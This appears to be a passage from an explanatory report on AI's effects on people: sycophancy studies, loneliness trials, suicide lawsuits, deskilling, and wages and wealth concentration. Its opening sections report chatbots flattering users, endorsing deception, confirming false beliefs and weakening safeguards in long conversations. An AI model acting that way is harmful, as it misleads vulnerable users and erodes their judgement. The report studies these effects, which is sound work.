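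In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulsive plans, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The update had done well in tests with users before its release, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

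Flattery can affect how people treat each other. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one less inclined to agree.

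People who talked with the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. One likely reason is that it mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Yet participants rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

The experiment measured what people said they were willing to do, and some of them may have been right not to apologise. Like Cathy Fang's four-week trial, it also had no group without a chatbot, so it shows that sycophancy makes advice worse but not that people would be better off without chatbots. (Effects on loneliness and dependence raise further questions about quality of life.)

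### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of these problems in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot on Claude.ai between December 12 and 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so they had access to data that outsiders rarely get, but the company was also studying its own product.

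They looked for three ways in which a conversation could distort a person's thinking or actions. In the first, the chatbot gives the person false beliefs, for example by confirming that colleagues and intelligence agencies are conspiring against them. In the second, the person lets the chatbot make a value judgement for them, for example by asking whether their partner is a bad person and accepting the answer. In the third, the person lets the chatbot do something for them that ought to reflect their own values, for example by sending a break-up message that it wrote.

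To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level is a large margin on a four-level scale. A conversation that a person would call moderate could be rated severe, so the rates are rough estimates.

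Of the three kinds of distortion, severe potential for false beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but each was above one in 10,000. In conversations with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, the chatbot rarely made things up. Much more often, it agreed too readily with a belief the user already held, and the user then built on its answer. The risk also depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

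If people hold 100 million chatbot conversations a day, and those conversations resemble the ones on Claude.ai, then

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00076 = 76{,}000$$

conversations a day have severe potential for false beliefs, or about 28 million a year. The number of people is smaller, because one person can have many such conversations. The assumption about resemblance is also doubtful. About 40% of conversations on Claude.ai were about software, so a chatbot that people use more for personal advice could have a higher rate.

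### Why potential is not the same as harm

"Potential" describes what a conversation could do to someone, and most of the 76,000 conversations may have done no lasting damage. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to that of a doctor's visit, since doctors have a lot of influence over what patients believe and do but usually use it in their patients' interest. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message may send it, feel that it says what they meant and never regret it. A transcript seldom shows a person's real values, so it usually can't show whether the chatbot led them away from them.

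The researchers also searched for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote that it "wasn't me". Others ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 48,000 and 18,000 cases daily.

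These figures could be too low, because people who regret a decision may not go back and tell the chatbot. They could also overstate the net harm, because many of these users wanted confirmation of something they already suspected and might have found it elsewhere. The researchers also analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see what the person believed a month earlier or later.

### A rise with no established cause

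Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over that period, especially from around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise began soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so the new models may have contributed. But it continued gradually for months, whereas a change in the models alone would have caused a more sudden increase. People also used Claude more for personal topics, but that can't explain the whole rise, because the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to talk about their problems, or more people in difficulty may have started giving ratings.

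The rise could be a side effect of better models. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 rated conversations have potential for distortion, and that 400 of the others are complaints about faulty code. If the code improves and those complaints stop, the share with potential for distortion rises from 2% to 3.3% (20 out of 600), even though no conversation has become more harmful. People choose whether to give ratings, so this data can't show whether Claude changed or the mix of people rating it did.

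### What people like and what is good for them

The same ratings show a conflict between users' approval and their interests. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't really theirs, probably because the researchers often identified those cases by expressions of regret, whereas someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to complain about it.

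Users' approval is therefore a poor guide to this kind of harm, but that doesn't mean a chatbot should ignore what users want. Some people would sincerely rather have a direct answer than a list of questions about their values, and a chatbot that kept refusing to give one would override their judgement in a different way.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would encourage chatbots to take over users' judgement. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into doing so, generated many answers to each and used one of Anthropic's preference models, which was meant to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, to pick the best. Choosing from more answers made little difference to how often the winning answer took over the user's judgement. Training on those scores would therefore be unlikely to make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't fix it either. The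 researchers suggest rewarding chatbots for users' long-term outcomes instead, which are much harder to measure than thumbs-up clicks.

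## Does using AI make people's lives better or worse?

For most people, chatbots seem to make little difference to well-being. A conversation can relieve loneliness for a while, but trials lasting several weeks have found no lasting benefit, and people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. These results are averages. A small number of people have suffered terrible harm after long chatbot use, while others have saved time or got help they would otherwise have gone without.

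### Chatbots and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the four-week trial mentioned earlier, which people often cite as evidence that chatbots cause loneliness. The 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

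People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for how participants had felt at the start. The researchers did not assign how long each person used the chatbot, so this correlation doesn't show that heavy use was the cause. Use was also light, averaging about five minutes a day and 28 minutes for the heaviest user, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

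The randomised part is less worrying. The March 2025 version of the paper reported that people assigned a voice ended up slightly less lonely than people assigned text, but only after adjusting for minutes of use. The voices led people to talk for longer, so that adjustment partly undoes the randomisation. It is safer to conclude that the assigned conditions made no clear difference. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but everyone used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain the drop.

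Chatbots designed for company do better in the short run. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale in both groups that talked, did not clearly change in the YouTube group, and rose by 5 points in the group that did nothing.

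In a second experiment, people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. A session lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average, leaving users less lonely than a control group that only answered a daily questionnaire. But the relief seems to have mostly worn off by the next day. Before their sessions, the chatbot users scored 37 on average over the week, while the control group scored 37, 35 and 33 on the second, third and fifth days.

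Relief that lasts an evening is still worth something to a lonely person, though other ways of spending the evening may help more. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion did, although the pairs of people had briefly met first.

Longer trials have found less benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, they found no significant overall difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. With so few participants, they could have missed a small effect.

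In a much larger trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's warmth matters by having 2,028 UK adults talk to one every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Some versions were cold and formal, while others joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

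People grew more attached to the chatbot even as the novelty faded, and each week they became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. By the researchers' measures, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of dependence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. But after a month, the chatbot's warmth had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health.

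A month may be too short for real damage to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, heavier users had lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. But all three were measured at the same time, so the study can't show which came first. Use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being at the second.

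### Two weeks without AI

Most people use chatbots for practical tasks, and even this may make them a little lonelier. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants and used a browser extension to block the most popular ones. One group gave them up for two weeks, and the control group for one day.

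The two-week group became less lonely than the control group by 0.10 standard deviations. If loneliness follows a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but did not spend significantly more time working. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked a chatbot, which suggests that AI had been replacing small exchanges that people don't usually think of as socialising. Flattery from chatbots may also matter. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social contact.

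The two-week trial had several limitations. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who completed the two weeks without AI got an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for the control group. More of the control group dropped out. The trial also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, and those people may benefit from it most. On the other hand, about a fifth of the two-week group who finished the study had used AI anyway, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was. The trial found no significant change in mood or general psychological well-being.

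| Trial | Length | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One week | A companion chatbot with a daily questionnaire | Less loneliness just after each session |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks | Two weeks without AI with one day without it | Slightly less loneliness without AI |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Three weeks | Replika with word games | No clear overall effect |
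| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Voice with text, and different types of conversation | No clear effect |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Warm chatbots with cold ones | More attachment, no effect on health |

The first two results are compatible because De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt minutes after a friendly conversation, while Zhao and colleagues measured what happened when regular users changed their habits. In the second trial, people who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from giving up AI, so short trials with new users may miss some of the harm.

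### Deaths, delusions and lawsuits

A slow harm can lead to a sudden death. In several lawsuits, families say that a relative confided in a chatbot for weeks or months, grew more attached or more deluded, and then died by suicide. Even if no single message explains the death, the families argue that the product failed in a way its maker could have prevented. If they are right, each death was an accident in the same sense as a fatal car crash, and a slow harm helped cause it.

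In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. A tester who checked only the first few answers would miss this fault, and the people who talk to the chatbot most are the most exposed to it.

OpenAI made the statement on the day the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued it over his death. In its reply to the court, the company denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on another suit, in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to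 try to kill himself.

As of October 25, 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to an app company's summary of court records (Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*). The main ruling so far came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her case against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI later settled that case and others, so no jury decided whether its chatbots had caused the deaths. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, but it had also had serious trouble earning money (Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

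OpenAI now faces many more cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed over two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the private plaintiffs, says that one case concerns the death of a 15-year-old. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling harmful products safe. They allege that the products encouraged suicide and delusions, and also that they made users emotionally dependent and damaged their critical thinking, so courts may have to consider slow harms alongside deaths.

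Lawsuits don't show how common such cases are. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning in a given week. It also estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be more than a million people. In Denmark, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found 38 whose chatbot use may have had harmful consequences, such as stronger delusions. The true number is probably higher, because staff would record chatbot use only if it came up.

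The net effect on deaths is unknown and could be large in either direction. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's roughly 850 million weekly users died at that rate, there would be

$$850{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00009 \approx 76{,}500$$

deaths among them each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If ChatGPT raised the risk by only 1%, it would cause about 765 extra deaths a year, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent as many. Either figure is far above the 14 deaths that NHTSA linked to frontal Autopilot crashes over more than five years.

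The 1% figure is invented, and ChatGPT's users may differ from the world's population. But a trial of 2,000 people would be much too small to detect a change of this size. Lawsuits wouldn't show whether the change was an increase or a decrease either, because families sue over deaths, not over suicides that a chatbot prevented.

### Losing a skill

People may also lose abilities that they hand over to AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, is the clinical study mentioned earlier in which doctors became worse at finding growths on their own. Four centres in Poland had started using an AI tool that highlights possible adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the tool in the three months before it was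 introduced with those in the three months after.

Before the AI tool was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without the tool, they found at least one in only 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies, a drop of about a fifth. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

Nobody randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI, so patients in the later unaided group may have had fewer growths to find. The doctors were also busier in the second period, performing 1,382 colonoscopies including those with AI, so tiredness may have made them less thorough. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. Because AI usually increases detection in randomised trials, this low rate makes it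 more likely that something besides lost skill had changed.

Suppose, however, that the whole six-point drop was real and caused by AI. Patients could still come out ahead. Across 21 randomised trials with about 18,000 patients, Cesare Hassan and colleagues (2023) found that doctors detected adenomas in 44% of examinations with AI and 36% without. If doctors who had grown used to the tool found adenomas in only 30% of unaided examinations, and $p$ is the share of examinations that use AI, total detection would rise as long as

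$$44p + 30(1-p) > 36,$$

which is true when $p$ is above about 0.43. A hospital that uses the tool every day would therefore benefit on average, while one that uses it occasionally could do harm. This ignores what happens if the tool fails for a week, when patients would depend on the weakened skill.

The best evidence that AI can weaken learning comes from a randomised trial in a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some students a standard chatbot during maths practice. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but when they sat an exam without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm to exam results.

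AI can also make people more skilled. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-service workers, a minority of whom got an AI tool that suggested replies. When the tool broke down, workers who had used it still did better than before they got it. They had apparently learned from its suggestions, which they could read, judge and change before sending.

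### Work and time

There is little evidence so far that AI has made workers less happy or less healthy, but the best long-term data are old. *Artificial Intelligence and the Wellbeing of Workers* (2025), by Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella, used surveys that followed German workers from 2000 to 2020. People in occupations more exposed to AI did not become less satisfied or mentally less healthy than other workers, and their physical health improved slightly. When the researchers measured exposure by workers' own reports rather than by occupation, they found small declines in job and life satisfaction. The data predate ChatGPT, when AI at work often meant software running in the background.

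More recent experiments suggest that generative AI could make some work duller. Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) found that people who wrote something with AI's help and then did a different task alone felt less motivated and more bored than people who had worked alone throughout. But the tasks were short, and nobody's job depended on them.

In 2025 MIT disowned a student paper with a much more dramatic result, saying it had no confidence in the data. The paper reported that 82% of scientists at a materials company became less satisfied with their work after the company introduced AI, and this claim still circulates.

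Time savings are easier to establish. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. The companies randomly chose who got an AI assistant built into their email and office software. In the second half of the experiment, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours.

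That may be worth more to people's lives than the same two hours saved during the working day. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations such as teaching, accounting and journalism. Users of chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time, roughly an hour a week, and mostly spent it on other work. Their employers may have benefited, but an hour that goes into more work does little for a worker's quality of life unless the new tasks are better or the pay rises. (Workers who lose their jobs to AI are a different matter, and belong with the question of who gains financially.)

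### Access to advice

Chatbots give advice at any hour for little or no money, and people act on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Their well-being was no higher than the control group's.

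An automatic filter, followed by a manual check, found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages. Because the control group also had a pleasant conversation with a chatbot, the trial doesn't show what happens to people who would otherwise have nobody to ask. A single conversation is also unlikely to change how someone feels about life weeks later, even if the advice was good.

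People with access to a knowledgeable chatbot can't always make use of its knowledge. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. When AI models were given the descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important details or missed the right suggestion among several others. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details.

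The strongest result comes from Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested it on 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% over eight weeks, much more than in a group on a waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, which ordinary chatbot users can't count on. The trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a human therapist, but the waiting list is the right comparison for someone who faces a long wait for treatment.

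### The social media precedent

Researchers have studied social media for much longer than AI, and their findings suggest that people can keep using a product that makes them slightly less happy. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The people who left gained about an hour a day, some of which they spent with friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who stayed.

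The people who left Facebook also knew less about the news, which was a drawback of leaving. Before the experiment, a typical user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and most still wanted about that much afterward. An economist who looked only at that price would conclude that Facebook was making its users much better off.

Leaving Facebook improved well-being by about as much as two weeks without AI reduced loneliness, which Zhao and colleagues put at 0.10. But the Facebook result is for an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, while giving up AI had no detectable effect on mood or general well-being.

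An experiment of this kind can't show what happens when a technology reaches everyone. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) comes closer, because it uses a natural experiment in which Facebook arrived at whole colleges at once. Its arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect other research has found for losing a job. The harm was greater among students who had more reason to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus.

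That mechanism probably doesn't carry over well to AI, because chatbots don't show users a stream of other people's holiday photographs. AI's harms to well-being seem more likely to come from replacing contact with people, from dependence and from flattery, so the size of Facebook's effect is a poor forecast of AI's. The commercial pressures are more similar. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which gives it a stronger reason to keep people talking, whether or not the extra conversation helps them.

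*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth, raises the question of whether people might use AI mainly because others do. The researchers asked US college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked what would change if most students at the same college left too. On average, users were willing to pay $28 for everyone to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Many people were using these apps mainly because being the only one without them was worse.

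A chatbot is useful even if nobody else has one, so AI lacks the most obvious feature that traps people into using a product they wish nobody used. But competition could still trap them. A student who enjoys writing essays may use AI because everyone else does and the teacher grades them against each other, and an office worker may use it to keep up with faster colleagues. Both might prefer that nobody used AI for those tasks, but sensibly refuse to be the first to stop. Usage figures and subscription payments would then overstate how much AI improves their lives, and so would a trial that took AI away from a few people while their competitors kept it.

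## Is AI concentrating wealth?

AI is probably making rich Americans richer, mainly by raising the price of shares they already owned. The evidence that it has moved income from workers to owners is much weaker. Workers' share of US income is at a record low, but most of the decline came before generative AI. The clearest signs of harm are among people in their early twenties looking for their first office job.

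### From wages to profits

The labour share is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The rest goes to people who own capital, such as machines, buildings, software and companies. Suppose a company replaces a clerk who earns $50,000 a year with software that costs $20,000 a year. The software company receives $20,000 and the employer keeps the other $30,000 as profit, unless competition forces it to cut its prices. The clerk may find another job, but if thousands of clerks are looking for work at the same time, they will probably have to accept lower pay.

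For incomes, the Gini coefficient (the Gini index mentioned earlier) is the average gap between all pairs of people, divided by twice the average income:

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}},$$

where $x_i$ is one person's income, $n$ is the number of people and $\bar{x}$ is their average income.

In a simple example, ten people earn the same wage and one of them also owns all the capital. AI then raises total income by 10% but lowers the share paid as wages from 60% to 50%.

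| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Wage of each person | $60,000 | $55,000 |
| Owner's income from capital | $400,000 | $550,000 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Nine of the ten people are poorer, even though the group's total income grew. It would have had to grow by 20% to keep their wages at $60,000. A falling labour share makes people unequal only because few people own capital. If all ten had owned equal amounts of it, each person's income would have risen from $100,000 to $110,000 and the Gini coefficient would have stayed at zero.

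### Fixed costs and share prices

A leading AI model costs a huge amount to develop but little to provide to each additional customer, so a company with many customers can spread the development cost more thinly than a small rival can. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) adds that AI is useful for developing better AI, which could help the leading companies pull further ahead. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, presents this as one possible scenario. In the opposite scenario, competition makes AI cheap and available to everyone, and small businesses gain as much as large ones. In November he said that competition had kept access fairly broad so far, according to the news agency IANS (2026).

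AI can also concentrate wealth without anyone losing a job. The richest tenth of US households own nearly 90% of the shares that households hold, and the poorer half own about 1%. If excitement about AI adds $1 trillion to the value of those shares, the richest tenth gain almost $900 billion and the poorer half gain about $10 billion. Wealth also becomes more concentrated without such excitement in a model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019), where automation raises the return on wealth, so people who own a lot of it grow richer relative to everyone else while wages at the bottom stagnate.

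### A record low with a long history

In US businesses other than farms, workers received 52.8% of income in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Their share was 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). If workers still had their share from 2000, they would receive 21% more of today's income than they do (63.9 / 52.8 = 1.21).

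AI can't explain most of the fall in the labour share since 2000. The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least three-fifths of that fall had probably happened before ChatGPT existed. Economists have blamed competition from imports, weaker unions, older kinds of automation and the growing power of large companies. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the economy's recent productivity gains predate AI.

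The latest drop is harder to dismiss, because the labour share fell by 0.9 points in a single quarter while corporate profits rose by 9%. However, quarterly figures fluctuate, and statisticians often revise them. The measure also counts the money companies need to replace worn-out equipment as income that doesn't go to workers. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so a boom in data centres can lower the labour share without making owners richer by the same amount.

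Figures on wealth are less consistent. In July, Barr said that the richest 10% of US households held 59% of all wealth, the richest 0.1% held 15% and the poorer half held less than 3%. *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on a speech he gave in November, puts the top 10%'s share at nearly three-quarters and the top 1%'s at about a third. Wealth can't have shifted that much in four months, so the two sets of figures must use different data or definitions, or one of them is wrong. Neither set shows how much of the concentration is due to AI.

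The stock market shows the effect of AI more directly. In October 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, became the first company worth $5 trillion. By then the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, made up about 40% of its value, and most of them were investing heavily in AI. At the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000, the ten largest made up roughly 27%. The valuations of private AI companies rose even faster. OpenAI's went from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later, and Anthropic's went from about $62 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026.

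Ordinary savers could not easily buy shares in either company during those rises. The economist Philip Trammell argues that this kind of private ownership is already concentrating wealth, according to Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*. But high valuations can also collapse. If AI companies turn out to be worth half as much as investors think, the people who gained most from the boom will lose most. (Not all the gains go to rich individuals, either. A charitable foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI in late 2025.)

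### Young workers and missing jobs

The best-known evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare employment in jobs that AI could do to different degrees. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to workers of the same age in less exposed ones. JBizNews' *New Grads Face The Tightest Entry-Level Labor Market In Years* reports that employment fell by roughly 20% among junior software developers but rose among older workers in comparable positions.

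The 13% figure comes from comparing people within the same company, so a company-wide hiring cut caused by high interest rates, for example, would affect both groups and mostly cancel out. The decline was also concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but a company that had hired too many programmers and too few sales staff would produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect.

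Government records show a similar trend. In *You're (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the fifth of state-level industries most exposed to AI, mostly because companies hired fewer people. But hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had started using it for serious work. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March 2022, and technology companies were ending a hiring spree, so at least the first part of the drop probably had causes other than AI.

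*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), published in November, covers workers of all ages. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, compared the number of white-collar jobs with its growth trend from 2005 to 2019. They found about 31.9 million such jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend predicts. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They also found that the shortfall came mostly from workers never being hired, rather than from layoffs.

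The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic-era over-hiring may account for part of the gap. Its size also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace. They also found a more specific sign of AI's influence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. However, that average includes the hiring boom, which was unusually strong in technology. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US has Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its partners and more than $500 million to spend on preparing workers for AI, which gives it some incentive to conclude that AI matters a lot.

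Low hiring in general is a serious rival explanation for young graduates' difficulties. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* calls it a major cause and notes that only 2.3% of young graduates work in the information sector, where AI's effects should be among the largest. But sectors are a crude guide to exposure to AI. By the institute's own figures, 63% of young graduates have professional, management, business or financial jobs, and many of those involve work that AI can do. *Frozen job ladder*, from the Canadian bank RBC, says it is too early to blame AI for a lasting change, because productivity was growing at an annual rate of only 0.8%, compared with more than 3% when computers and the internet spread.

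Employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and attributed 121,401 of them, about 20%, to AI, according to 方. In October, they attributed only 1,265 to AI. A company may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI than that its sales are weak, so these figures reflect employers' stated reasons more than AI's actual effect on jobs. In November, Barr still saw "relatively little displacement" of workers overall, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

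AI could also hold down pay without reducing the number of jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations by how much people used Anthropic's chatbot for the work. After 2023, real wage growth in the most exposed occupations was 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been, and 10.7% lower in the worst-paid quarter, with no clear effect on top earners. They estimate a loss of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. They found no effect on employment, but this may be because their figures combine all ages and so hide a decline among the young. Edlich and Slok both work for Apollo, an investment company. Their result needs confirmation, especially as *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found that employment fell while pay barely changed.

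### Smaller gaps within a job

Within a single job, AI often helps the weakest workers most. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023), college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses. AI cut the time they needed by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%, and people who had done badly without it improved the most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern among the customer-service workers mentioned earlier. AI raised productivity by about 15% on average, but the most experienced workers gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

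This doesn't mean that incomes become more equal. If AI lets a beginner do as well as an expert, the employer may pay both a beginner's wage and keep the difference. The gap between jobs can also grow while the gap within each job shrinks. Barr cites a survey in which 43% of workers with graduate degrees had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with no more than a high school education. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, forecasts that more than 70% of declining employment will be in the lower-paid 40% of jobs and about 60% of growing employment will be in the higher-paid 40%. Only about one in seven of the workers who need to move could do so with little or no retraining.

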